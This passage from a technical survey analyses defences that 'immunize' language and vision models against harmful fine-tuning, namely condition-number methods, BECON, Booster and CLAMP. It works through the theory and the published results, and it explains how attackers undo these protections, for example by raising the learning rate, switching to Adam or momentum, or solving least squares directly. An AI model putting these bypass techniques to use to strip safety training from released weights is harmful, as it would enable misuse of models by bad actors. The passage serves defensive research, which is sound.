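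Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a large κ is necessary but not sufficient for slow training. It is necessary only if the learning rate is sensible, since a tiny one makes training slow whatever κ is. With step size 1/σmax, a small κ guarantees fast convergence, so the classical rate is useful for the other half of immunization. Condition (b) in the definition of Zheng and colleagues keeps the useful task's condition number low, so the rate guarantees that harmless users can train the final layer quickly. Condition (a) requires a large κ for the harmful task, but this does not guarantee that training on that task will be slow.

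### The harmful labels decide where the error lies

If the starting error stayed at (1, 1), a developer who tried to solve this by making the flat direction even flatter would make the problem worse. With a flat curvature of 0.000001, κ would be a million, but the first step would leave only a millionth of the excess loss.

In linear probing, however, the starting error changes along with the curvature. If the attacker's final layer starts at zero, the model predicts zero for every input, so the starting loss doesn't depend on the extractor θ. The lowest reachable loss doesn't depend on θ either, as long as θ is invertible. Shrinking a feature makes its direction flatter, but the attacker then needs a proportionally larger weight on it, so the starting excess loss along that direction stays the same. When θ and the data covariance are both diagonal, θ therefore sets how fast each part of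 the loss disappears but not its starting size, which depends on the harmful inputs and labels.

In the earlier example, the harmful covariance is K_H = diag(4, 1), so the curvatures on the raw inputs are 4 and 1 and the harmful condition number is 4. The extractor θ = diag(1, 10) changes the curvatures to 4 and 100, which raises the condition number to 25. We assume a step size of 1/σmax throughout.

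If the harmful labels depend only on the first input, training on the raw inputs finishes in one step. With the extractor, each step leaves 92% of the excess loss, so halving it takes nine steps. If the labels depend only on the second input, halving the excess loss takes two steps on the raw inputs, but training with the extractor finishes in one step. In that case immunization makes harmful training faster, even though it raises κ about sixfold.

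Since the algorithm of Zheng and colleagues ignores the harmful labels, it cannot tell these two cases apart.

### Gradient size and plateaus

Nguyen and colleagues replace the classical rate with bounds that also involve the size of the harmful gradient. Write E for the excess harmful loss and g for its gradient. They assume that the curvature lies between σmin and σmax everywhere, with σmin positive, and begin from two inequalities:

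2σmin E ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ 2σmax E.

The right-hand inequality holds because a gradient step of size 1/σmax lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2σmax), and the loss cannot fall by more than E. The left-hand inequality follows from strong convexity, which keeps the loss at or above a quadratic with curvature σmin that has the same value and slope as the loss at the current point. The minimum of this quadratic is ‖g‖²/(2σmin) below the current loss, so E can be no larger than that.

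From these they derive an upper bound on what is left after one more step:

E(t+1) ≤ (1 − 1/κ) E(t) + [(σmax η − 1)²/(2σmax)] ‖g(t)‖².

At η = 1/σmax the last term vanishes and leaves the classical rate, stated for the loss instead of the distance. They also derive a lower bound, which is the kind a defender needs. For κ > 2 and a learning rate between 1/(κσmax) and 2/σmax, it is

E(t+1) ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ E(t) − (η − 1/(κσmax))(1 − 1/κ²) ‖g(t)‖².

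Applying it from the first step to the last gives their Theorem 3.3:

E(t+1) ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ E(0) − (η − 1/(κσmax))(1 − 1/κ²) Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁻ⁱ⁾ ‖g(i)‖²,

where i runs from 0 to t. A similar bound covers smaller learning rates. The paper prints these sums starting at i = 1, which must be a slip, since the proof's own recursion includes the first gradient. As printed, the theorem would guarantee that about 0.499 of excess loss remains after one step from (1, 1), when the true figure is 0.0005.

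Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the lower bound that the developer should make κ large and should also make the harmful gradients small, so that the released model sits on a *plateau* where a gradient step on harmful data makes little progress. Their algorithm, BECON, tries to do both.

A lower bound on excess loss is informative only while it is positive, because excess loss is never negative. From (1, 1), the corrected bound after one step is 0.499 − 0.999, or about −0.50, and it stays negative at every later step. From (0, 1), the bound stays positive for a little over 400 steps. It is 58% of the initial excess loss after 100 steps, when 82% remains, and 6% after 346 steps, when half remains.

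For large κ and η = 1/σmax, the one-step bound is positive only if ‖g‖² is below roughly σmax E, which is half the largest value the two inequalities allow. If the starting point doesn't meet this condition, raising κ further can't make the bound positive.

In fact, κ enters the lower bound only because the proof gives something away. An earlier line of the same proof reads

E(t+1) ≥ E(t) − η(1 − σmin η/2) ‖g(t)‖²,

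with no condition number in it. Nguyen and colleagues then use the inequality ‖g‖² ≤ 2σmax E to replace part of the gradient term, and this brings in κ and weakens the bound. For the start at (0, 1), the earlier line is exact at every step. So the theorem supports the advice about small gradients better than it supports the advice about large κ.

If a developer flattens the harmful loss by the same factor in every direction, the gradient shrinks, but the largest stable learning rate grows by that factor, so an attacker who raises η accordingly trains as fast as before. Rosati and colleagues make this objection to flattening the loss in general. A plateau slows training only if some other direction is steep enough to keep the learning rate down. The relevant quantity is therefore ‖g‖²/(σmax E), which by the left-hand inequality cannot be smaller than 2/κ. A large κ makes a plateau that slows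 training possible, but the starting error must also lie mostly in the flat directions.

Another difficulty is that Theorem 3.3 depends on the gradients along the whole attack, which the developer cannot measure before release. For a convex loss this is easy to fix. With any constant learning rate below 2/σmax, gradient descent never increases the size of the gradient, so the gradient at release bounds all the later ones:

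E(t) ≥ E(0) − tη ‖g(0)‖².

Halving the excess loss therefore takes at least E(0)/(2η‖g(0)‖²) steps. With η = 1, the bound from (0, 1) is 250 steps, reasonably close to the true 346. From (1, 1) it is a quarter of a step, which is no protection. Unlike κ, E(0) and ‖g(0)‖ take little compute to estimate, provided the developer has harmful data like the attacker's and knows roughly how low the harmful loss can go.

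A small gradient could also mean that the model has almost finished learning the harmful task. The errors (0, 1) and (0.001, 0) both give a gradient of size 0.001, but the excess loss is 0.0005 at the first and a thousand times smaller at the second. Nguyen and colleagues respond in an appendix that a small gradient bounds the excess loss tightly only when σmin is not small, and their method deliberately makes σmin small. They also continue to train the model on refusals to keep it away from the harmful optimum. They show algebraically that a plateau far from the optimum is possible, but the developer still has to check that the harmful loss there is high.

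### Step counts based on the smoothness constant

Rosati and colleagues count an attacker's steps in terms of the smoothness constant L. Their Proposition 1 concerns gradient descent on any smooth loss, convex or not, with step size 1/L. To find a point where the gradient is no larger than ε, it gives

k ≥ L²‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²/ε².

Proposition 2 is the Nesterov result mentioned earlier, k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²/ε) − 1 for an excess loss of ε.

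Both of these bounds give a number of steps that is enough for the attacker to succeed, whereas a defender wants a number of steps that the attacker cannot do without. The paper calls them lower bounds, which is correct in the sense that any k at least this large is enough. In the proof of Proposition 1, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). The total decrease over k steps cannot exceed the initial excess loss, so at least one of the k gradients must be small. Setting the resulting upper limit on the smallest gradient norm equal to ε and solving for k gives a number of steps by which the attacker is sure to have succeeded, but the proof does not rule out earlier success.

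The quadratic example, with L = 1, shows how much earlier that can be.

| Starting error | Target | Steps that suffice, by the formula | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Gradient of at most 0.001 | 2,000,000 (Proposition 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Gradient of at most 0.001 | 1,000,000 (Proposition 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Excess loss of at most 0.0005 | 89 (Proposition 2) | 1 |

In the second row, the attacker meets the gradient-size target before training begins because the starting point is already on a plateau, even though the harmful loss has not fallen at all. A step count based on gradient size can overstate or understate progress. In the third row, the step count is for the accelerated method, whose first step is an ordinary gradient step.

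Rosati and colleagues also point out that no method using only gradients can beat Nesterov's rate. This lower bound is correct, but it describes the worst case over a class of functions. Drori and Taylor (2021), in *On the oracle complexity of smooth strongly convex minimization*, describe the relevant quantity as the least effort a method needs to reach a given worst-case accuracy. Proving such a bound involves constructing a function in the class that is hard to minimize. *The exact information-based complexity of smooth convex minimization* (2016) does this for smooth convex functions, and its result covers every method that uses only the function's values and gradients.

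The classic hard function is a chain, in which each parameter is tied to the next and only the first is pulled towards its target. Starting from zero, each gradient step reaches one more parameter, so after 50 steps the fifty-first has not yet moved. *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) also uses chains, for a wider class of functions whose curvature can grow with the gradient, and derives its bound from the length of the longest chain the class permits. There is no particular reason to expect a harmful fine-tuning loss to have this structure.

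Raising the largest curvature, and L with it, directly lowers the largest stable learning rate. Rosati and colleagues use this effect in spectral deformation, a method that raises the curvature so far that any stable learning rate is too small to be useful. But a smaller learning rate slows training only if the gradient doesn't grow enough to compensate. If a developer multiplies every feature in a linear probe by ten, L rises a hundredfold and the attacker has to divide the learning rate by a hundred, but predictions improve exactly as fast as before.

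### Attackers who use a different algorithm

All the bounds above, except the worst-case ones, assume a particular algorithm, but an attacker with the weights can choose a different one. Nguyen and colleagues state their bounds for gradient descent on the full dataset and leave training on random batches, the usual practice, to future work.

Changing the learning rate during training is enough to remove the slowdown in the quadratic example. From (1, 1), a step with η = 1 removes the steep error and leaves (0, 0.999). A second step with η = 1,000 multiplies the flat error by 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0. A learning rate of 1,000 would normally make the steep error grow rapidly, but here there is none left. This would be much harder to arrange in a real problem with many different curvatures and some rounding error, though several practical methods use the same idea.

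An attacker can use momentum with less knowledge of the curvatures. On strongly convex losses, the worst-case number of steps grows with √κ for accelerated methods and with κ for plain gradient descent. A developer who makes κ a hundred times larger therefore raises the worst-case count for an attacker using an accelerated method only about tenfold. Adam, the usual choice for fine-tuning language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. From (1, 1), its first step moves both parameters by the same amount despite the thousandfold gap in curvature. Adam's advantage shrinks when the flat directions are mixtures of many parameters.

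With squared loss, the attacker doesn't need to take steps at all. Least squares has a closed-form solution,

w\* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

which a computer can find by solving a system of linear equations. With an invertible extractor θ the solution is simply θ⁻¹w\*, and the condition number affects only the rounding error. As a rule of thumb, κ = 1,000 costs about three of the roughly sixteen digits in standard double-precision arithmetic. For a few thousand features the calculation takes seconds on a laptop, so an attacker who only wants a linear probe has little reason to use gradient descent.

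This does not contradict the worst-case theorems. According to *On Lower Complexity Bounds for Large-Scale Smooth Convex Optimization* (2013), the classical hard functions for smooth convex problems come from least-squares problems, which have closed-form solutions. They are hard only for an algorithm that has to learn about the function from gradients alone. Even then, the difficulty depends on the number of parameters. *On Lower and Upper Bounds in Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2014) notes that d + 1 iterations give enough information to find the minimum of a strongly convex quadratic in d parameters exactly, whatever κ is. The classical lower bound it quotes applies only when the number of gradient evaluations is less than d/2.

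For the two-parameter example, this means three iterations. Full fine-tuning of a language model has billions of parameters and no closed-form solution, so neither shortcut applies directly. An attacker has to rely on momentum, Adam or approximate curvature information, and the linear theory does not predict how well these work on a deep network.

### What a defender can claim

A useful claim has to name the algorithm, the harmful data and the learning rates it covers. For a linear model with squared loss, such a claim is available. Suppose a share p of the initial excess loss lies in directions whose curvature is at most σf, where σf is no more than half of σmax. Then for plain gradient descent with any constant learning rate below 2/σmax, the fraction of the initial excess loss remaining after t steps is at least

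p(1 − 2σf/σmax)²ᵗ.

This follows from the exact solution of the recursion, since no permitted learning rate can shrink a flat direction's error faster than that. If half the loss lies in directions a thousand times flatter than the steepest one, at least about a third of the original loss remains after 100 steps. The gradient bound gives no useful guarantee here, because the steep half of the loss dominates the gradient. However, the developer has to know the flat directions and how much of the harmful loss lies in them, which requires the harmful labels as well as the inputs.

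The claim is about loss, and a model may start giving harmful answers well before its loss on harmful data reaches the minimum. If it does so once two-thirds of the excess loss has gone, a guarantee that one-third remains does not prevent harmful answers. Knowing whether the guarantee helps would require measuring how loss relates to behaviour in that model.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can prevent customers from using momentum, changing the learning rate or solving the problem directly, but it would need the bound to hold for every harmful dataset that a customer might plausibly upload. A developer who releases weights can apply the bound only to users who train in the assumed way. Rosati and colleagues consider a higher training cost a deterrent only to attackers with little skill or money.

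## Condition-number defences tested on deep networks

The theorems about the linear extractor θ do not apply directly to deep networks, but researchers have used the same ideas to build defences for deep networks and have then attacked those defences.

### Image classifiers under linear probing

Zheng and colleagues started with two existing image classifiers, a small convolutional network called ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The useful task was classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark. Stanford Cars (16,185 images of 196 car models) and Country211 (images sorted into 211 countries) are harmless datasets that stood in for harmful ones. The immunization changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 and the last transformer block of the ViT.

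The attacker then used linear probing on the network's features. ResNet18 produces 512 features per image, and the ViT produces 768. The table gives the condition numbers as multiples of their values in the original network, averaged over three seeds.

| | ResNet18, Cars | ResNet18, Country211 | ViT, Cars | ViT, Country211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful κ | × 2.4 | × 3.3 | × 7.9 | × 20.9 |
| Useful κ | × 0.70 | × 0.40 | × 0.32 | × 0.70 |
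| Immunization ratio (RIR) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| ImageNet accuracy before | 68.24% | 68.24% | 81.78% | 81.78% |
| ImageNet accuracy after | 62.36% | 65.01% | 82.79% | 83.17% |

Every RIR was well above 1, and the method beat all three baselines on this measure. But on ResNet18 the harmful condition number only about doubled or tripled. Under the classical rate, a 2.4-fold increase in κ means about 2.4 times as many steps in the worst case, or about 1.5 times for an attacker using an accelerated method.

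After immunization, ResNet18 lost 5.9 points of ImageNet accuracy when the harmful task was Cars and 3.2 when it was Country211, while the ViT gained one or two points. Most of the change in both networks probably comes from training them further rather than from immunization itself, because on Cars all three baselines also lowered ResNet18's accuracy by more than four points and slightly improved the ViT's.

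The condition numbers are rough estimates. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues computed them on 20 random groups of 100 images and averaged the results. A group of 100 images can produce at most 100 nonzero curvatures, so most of the 512 or 768 directions are flat in each group, and the calculation leaves them out. An attacker who trains on the whole dataset faces a different Hessian, whose condition number may be quite different. Zheng and colleagues also used the RIR and the test accuracy to decide when to stop immunizing, which probably makes the reported figures look better than they should.

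Zheng and colleagues also ran the attack on Cars. For both networks, test accuracy rose most slowly on the features from their method. In a linear model this could only mean slower training, because an invertible θ leaves the lowest harmful loss unchanged. In a nonlinear network, immunization may instead have removed information about cars from the features, in which case the attacker would do worse however long the training ran. Solving the least-squares problem exactly on the old and new features would show which explanation is right.

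Since the network stays frozen, the attacker's loss is still convex in the weights of the final layer. The experiment suggests that a developer can worsen the conditioning of a real network's features for one task without worsening it for another, but it does not test an attacker who trains the network itself. The definition and the regularizers can still be used with deep networks, but the theorem that each small step moves κ in the right direction no longer applies, because its proof requires a linear extractor.

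### How BECON estimates curvature in a language model

Nguyen and colleagues apply BECON to language models whose attackers train parameters inside the network. Most of these attackers use LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each of several weight matrices. The harmful loss is no longer convex in the trained parameters, so Theorem 3.3, their lower bound on the remaining harmful loss, does not apply. BECON still uses the theorem as a guide, combining small harmful gradients with a large condition number.

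The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and adds penalties computed from a batch of harmful answers. The *plateau loss* measures how much one small harmful step would help an attacker. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss L_H. BECON moves a fixed distance ρ down the slope, to

θ_pert = θ − ρg/‖g‖,

and penalizes the drop L_H(θ) − L_H(θ_pert). For small ρ this drop is about ρ‖g‖, so reducing it makes the harmful gradient smaller. Examples whose loss changes most under the step get more weight.

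Differentiating a gradient norm normally requires second derivatives. BECON avoids them by subtracting two ordinary gradients:

∇L_H(θ) − ∇L_H(θ_pert) ≈ ρHg/‖g‖ = ρ∇‖g‖.

The right-hand side is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, as required.

For the condition number, BECON replaces the full Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton matrix*. This keeps the curvature that comes from the loss function and drops the part that comes from the network's own second derivatives. It is therefore the Hessian of the first-order approximation introduced earlier. For the usual language-model loss, one can estimate it from gradients alone:

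1. Take a batch of 16 harmful examples and split it into four groups of four.
2. Draw labels from the model's own predictions and compute the average gradient gₖ of each group.
3. Add up the matrices gₖgₖᵀ and multiply by a constant.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average. The proof assumes that labels are drawn from the model's predictions, which makes the expected gradient zero. Their code uses the real harmful labels instead, so the proof does not apply to it.

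Even this estimate is too large to write out in full, so BECON uses the largest ‖gₖ‖² in place of σmax and the smallest in place of σmin. It rewards an increase in the largest value and a decrease in the smallest, again using differences between gradients.

### How tight the stand-ins are

Apart from the constant factor, the largest singular value of the estimated matrix is at least the largest ‖gₖ‖², and its smallest nonzero singular value is at most the smallest ‖gₖ‖². The ratio of the two stand-ins is therefore a lower bound on the condition number of the estimate, which suits a defender who wants that number to be high.

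The stand-in for σmax is fairly tight, since with four groups the true value is at most four times as large, but the error in the stand-in for σmin has no similar limit. For example, if all four gradients have length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.99, both stand-ins equal 1, which would mean perfect conditioning. The true largest and smallest singular values are 3.97 and 0.01, so κ is 397.

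A more serious problem is that the estimate has at most four nonzero singular values, while the Gauss-Newton matrix has a row and a column for every trained parameter. With labels drawn from the model, the expected value of ‖gₖ‖² is proportional to the curvature contributed by the group's four examples, summed over all directions. Suppose each group's loss curves equally in every direction, but one group's curvature is ten times another's. The loss for the whole batch is then perfectly conditioned, with κ = 1, yet the expected stand-ins differ by a factor of ten. BECON can therefore improve its score by making the loss curve more on some examples than on others, even if the batch loss still curves equally in every direction.

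With real harmful labels, ‖gₖ‖² is the squared norm of the harmful gradient on four examples. Reducing the smallest of these values then has much the same effect as the plateau loss, while increasing the largest works against it. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of label with the plateau loss on and found that harmfulness differed by at most 1.7 points, so the choice of label seems to matter little for the complete method.

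They also measured the actual spectrum for one LoRA module in the last block of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. During immunization, σmin fell and σmax rose, as intended.

### Results in a fine-tuning service

In the service experiments, a customer uploads 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful by default, and the provider trains on them at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The *harmful score* is the percentage of answers to 699 malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B on sentiment classification (SST2), news classification (AGNEWS) and school maths problems (GSM8K). They compared BECON with ordinary safety training and three other defences:

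- Vaccine trains the model to withstand shifts in its internal representations.
- Lisa mixes safety data into the customer's fine-tuning.
- Booster, which failed against full-strength attacks in the tests described earlier, penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step.

BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Qwen-2 on maths, where Booster was slightly better. BECON's largest advantage over Booster was 15 points, for Gemma-2 on news. For Llama-2 on maths, the harmful score was 23.9 with ordinary safety training, 9.1 with Booster, 5.9 with Lisa and 3.7 with BECON. Accuracy on the maths task was 15.4% with BECON and 10.9% with ordinary safety training. When a quarter of the uploaded data was harmful, the Llama-2 maths scores were 27.9 for ordinary safety training, 13.5 for Booster and 7.1 for BECON.

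The protection also held when the harmful examples came from a different dataset than the one used for immunization, which is evidence for the generalization condition. With 10% harmful data, BECON's scores stayed below 3, while scores for ordinary safety training were between 11 and 16.

Nguyen and colleagues also adapted the method of Zheng and colleagues to Llama-2. The adapted method had harmful scores of 38.6, 38.0 and 27.8 on the three tasks, slightly worse than the 36.3, 34.6 and 23.9 from ordinary safety training. They were testing a competing team's method, and better tuning might improve its scores. But the method controls the conditioning of a final linear layer, and there is no obvious reason why that would slow an attacker who trains the layers beneath it.

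### Plateau or condition number?

The main ablation appears to support the theory. For Llama-2 on maths, the condition-number terms alone lowered the harmful score only from 23.9 to 20.1. The plateau loss alone lowered it to 10.4, and the two together to 3.7. Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for their claim that a large κ must be accompanied by small harmful gradients.

The full ablations in the paper's appendix give a different impression. Each cell below shows three harmful scores, for ordinary safety training, the condition-number terms alone, and all of BECON.

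| Model | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36.3 / 12.5 / 11.2 | 34.6 / 13.6 / 13.6 | 23.9 / 20.1 / 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8 / 20.0 / 16.2 | 39.9 / 14.2 / 4.2 | 32.1 / 8.7 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 33.9 / 7.3 / 3.3 | 31.0 / 7.1 / 2.9 | 14.5 / 3.6 / 2.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 17.5 / 6.0 / 2.7 | 15.4 / 4.0 / 1.3 | 7.8 / 3.1 / 4.8 |

In eleven of the twelve combinations, the condition-number terms alone achieved at least 70% of the full reduction, and for Qwen-3 on maths they did better alone than with the plateau loss. The exception is the combination in the main text.

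The ablation does not show that conditioning matters more than the theory suggests, because it does not cleanly separate conditioning from the suppression of harmful gradients. The condition-number terms use real harmful labels, so they also suppress harmful gradients on part of each batch. The Llama-2 results are consistent with this overlap. The plateau loss alone gave 13.1 on sentiment data and 15.9 on news data, close to the 12.5 and 13.6 from the condition-number terms. A cleaner test would run the condition-number terms alone with labels drawn from the model. The published comparison of labels kept the plateau loss on, so it doesn't settle the question.

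The plateau loss is also not new. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is close to Booster's penalty, and the two performed similarly on Llama-2, with 13.1 against 14.3 on sentiment, 15.9 each on news, and 8.9 against 9.1 on maths. The 8.9 comes from an appendix and differs, without explanation, from the 10.4 in the main ablation. Theorem 3.3 gives a theoretical reason for using a penalty that another team had already found useful.

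### Attackers who have the weights

In the open-weight experiments, the attacker trains Llama-2-7B on harmful data only, using LoRA and AdamW, a variant of Adam. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the learning rate separately. The table orders both sets of runs by learning rate times epochs, in units of 10⁻⁵. It includes RepNoise, a defence that tries to remove harmful information from the model's internal representations.

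| Learning rate | Epochs | Rate × epochs | BECON | Booster | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 10 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 16.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 20 | 27.5 | 24.3 | 15.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 25 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 9.6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 50 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 43.4 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 50 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 54.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.8 |
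| 10⁻³ | 5 | 500 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 56.1 |

Against the weakest attacks, BECON is very effective and far better than TAR, which scores 42.6 after five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. But an attacker can raise BECON's score from 1.0 to 47.9 by multiplying the learning rate by ten, which requires no extra computation. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their method slows harmful training but does not prevent it.

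For BECON and Booster, the harmful score depends almost entirely on the product of learning rate and epochs. A linear model behaves the same way when the learning rate η is small, because the remaining error (1 − ησ)ᵗ is then close to exp(−σηt), which depends only on ηt. This match doesn't confirm the theory, because the same pattern would appear if the model became harmful once its weights had moved a certain distance. AdamW, like Adam, evens out the size of the gradients, so that distance is also roughly proportional to the product of learning rate and epochs.

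The results give little evidence that the model's protection comes from conditioning. A large condition number slows an attacker only if some steep direction limits the learning rate. In these experiments, the attacker raised the rate a hundredfold and training still produced a harmful model. This is not a direct test of the bound, because AdamW has a different stability limit from plain gradient descent. But Booster, which has no condition-number term, performed about as well as BECON throughout the table.

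The comparison with RepNoise is less certain because each original figure comes from one random seed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated two settings with three seeds, RepNoise averaged 32.3 instead of 15.7 after 20 epochs, and 32.7 instead of 9.6 at the fivefold learning rate. BECON's averages, 25.6 and 33.4, were close to its original figures. The open-weight tables also have no undefended model, so they don't show how much attack effort BECON adds.

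BECON's score stayed below 6 under attacks that update all the weights. These attacks used only 100 harmful examples and learning rates no higher than 10⁻⁵, the range in which BECON also resists LoRA. The runs that varied training length lasted at most five epochs.

Immunization moderately reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy (science questions), from 76.3% to 71.7%, and on HellaSwag (everyday reasoning), from 59.0% to 55.3%, but barely changed it on the broader MMLU test. After harmless fine-tuning, the immunized model did better than the original on news (88.5% against 84.1%) but worse on maths (16.0% against 18.2%).

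The third application is unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. Nguyen and colleagues used Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method that makes unwanted text less likely, to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They then trained the model on some of the removed material. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology started at 26%, about what guessing would give. After three epochs of relearning, it rose to 51% with NPO alone and stayed at 26% with BECON added. With 60 relearning examples, it reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. The attack used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Protection disappeared quickly at higher rates in the open-weight experiments, so these figures are weak evidence of protection against a more determined attacker.

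### Limiting all future progress with CLAMP

BECON and Booster account for only one small step of fine-tuning, while an attacker may take thousands. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, propose CLAMP, a defence that tries to limit the attacker's progress over any number of steps. The developer simulates some harmful training, then adjusts the weights before release to reduce the improvement the attacker is predicted to make if training continues indefinitely from the first step.

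The prediction depends on harmful training being *locally contractive*, meaning that each update is smaller than the last. A simple version of the argument shows how this limits an endless attack. Suppose the last simulated update has length s, and each later one is at most q times as long as the one before, with q below 1. The total distance the weights can still travel is then at most

sq + sq² + sq³ + … = sq/(1 − q).

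With s = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the limit on how far the weights can travel is 0.99. If the true ratio is 0.999, they can travel ten times as far, and if updates stop shrinking there is no limit. The assumption that updates shrink by this ratio is local, so it has to keep holding as the weights move beyond the region the developer simulated. An attacker can also break it, for instance by increasing the learning rate during training, as many ordinary training runs do at the start, during warm-up.

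Contraction alone does not show that an attack will fail. In the one-parameter example from the beginning, with curvature 4 and η = 0.1, each update is 0.6 times the previous one. If the initial error is 1, the first update is 0.4 and the updates sum to 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1, which is the distance to the minimum, so the training succeeds even though it is contractive.

The same is true of any convex loss that has a minimum. If updates at a fixed learning rate keep shrinking by at least a constant factor, the weights settle at a point where the gradient is zero, and on a convex loss every such point is a global minimum. CLAMP can trap an attacker permanently only if the weights can settle somewhere else on the harmful loss, such as at a poor local minimum. The linear model explains how the limit works, but lasting protection depends on these other points, which deep networks can have and linear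 models lack.

CLAMP also penalises curvature along the directions in which harmful training moves, without forming the Hessian. This curvature is more closely tied to the attacker's progress than κ is. On a quadratic loss with curvature c along the gradient g, a single gradient step can reduce the loss by at most ‖g‖²/(2c), whatever the curvature in other directions.

Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstood long-horizon fine-tuning in classification, generative and autoregressive settings, while the models still performed well on harmless tasks and could be fine-tuned for them. Those results support the method against the attacks they ran. A test of the closed-form limit itself would continue each attack well past the simulated steps, record the ratio between successive updates, and check that it stays below the assumed q when the attacker changes the optimizer or the learning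 rate.

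## Stacked layers: changing the curvature without changing the function

In a linear model with squared loss, a developer can change the curvature only by changing the features, but in a network with several layers, a reparameterization can change the curvature without changing the function. A developer can therefore rewrite the weights before release so that the model behaves as before but further training is stable only with very small steps.

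### An example with three weights

Take the model

f = ab·x₁ + c·x₂.

The input x₁ passes through two linear layers of one weight each, and x₂ passes through one. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, and that the best values are 1 for the product ab and t for c. Apart from a constant, half the mean squared error is then

½(ab − 1)² + ½(c − t)².

Training starts at a point where ab already equals 1 but c is wrong. The curvature along c is 1 whatever a and b are. The Hessian block for a and b has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which one weight grows and the other shrinks, keeping ab constant.

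Multiplying a by 100 and dividing b by 100 leaves every output unchanged, but it forces a much smaller step size.

| | a = b = 1 | a = 100, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 2 | about 10,000 |
| Step size (1 / largest curvature) | 1/2 | 0.0001 |
| Factor by which each step multiplies the error in c | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Steps until the error in c is below 10% | 4 | about 23,000 |

The gradients of a and b are zero when ab fits exactly, so in exact arithmetic a larger step would do no harm. But real training uses random batches, which keep disturbing ab slightly. With a = 100, b = 0.01 and a step size of 0.001, each step makes an error in ab about nine times larger, so an error of one in a million exceeds 1 after seven steps.

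Rescaling does not slow the correction of errors in the product ab itself. With a = 100, the gradient for b is 100 times larger than with a = 1, and each small change in b moves the product 100 times as far. Together these effects speed up the correction of ab by a factor of about a² + b², which cancels the smaller step size. In both columns of the table, one step removes nearly all of a small error in ab. If the attacker uses a step size of 0.0001 on both versions, rescaling even helps the attacker, because the error in ab takes about 11,500 steps to fall below 10% of its starting value when a = b = 1, but only one step when a = 100. So rescaling slows only what the model has to learn through other weights, and it slows harmless tasks as much as harmful ones.

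The idea comes from a debate about whether flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that rescaling the layers at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing the function. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that the largest curvature at a minimum of a stack of linear layers can also be arbitrarily high if one weight matrix is small enough, like b = 0.01 in the example. The same rescaling works with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and keep positive ones. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) explains that multiplying each layer of such a network by a positive constant leaves its function unchanged as long as the constants multiply to 1.

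### A lower bound on curvature from the weights

Rosati and colleagues turn this observation into a defence, starting from a bound that connects the curvature of a deep network to its weight matrices. With one weight per layer, a three-layer linear network is f = a·m·b·x, and its second derivative with respect to a and b is m·x. Multiplying the middle weight m by a thousand therefore multiplies that entry of the Hessian by a thousand.

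For full matrices, the second derivatives with respect to two layers form a block of the Hessian. The theorem assumes that some block is a product ABC, where B is the weight matrix of another layer and A and C contain everything else, such as the inputs and the slopes of the activations. Writing σ₁ for a matrix's largest singular value and σᵣ for its r-th largest, the bound is

σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(B) · σₛ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

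for whichever r and s make the right-hand side largest. The two cosines lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the directions that one matrix stretches line up with those that the next one stretches. If they don't line up at all, the bound is zero.

The proof has two steps. First, a matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as that of any of its blocks, so one block with a large singular value is enough to make the Hessian's large. Second, the largest singular value of a product of matrices is at least the product of their largest singular values multiplied by the cosines. Linear regression falls outside the theorem because its Hessian contains no weight matrix.

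Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on tiny networks with four units per layer, averaging over 30 random seeds. When they set the chosen singular value to 1,000 in a ReLU network, the bound averaged 309 and the true largest curvature averaged 580. In a single attention layer, the averages were 261 and 1,400.

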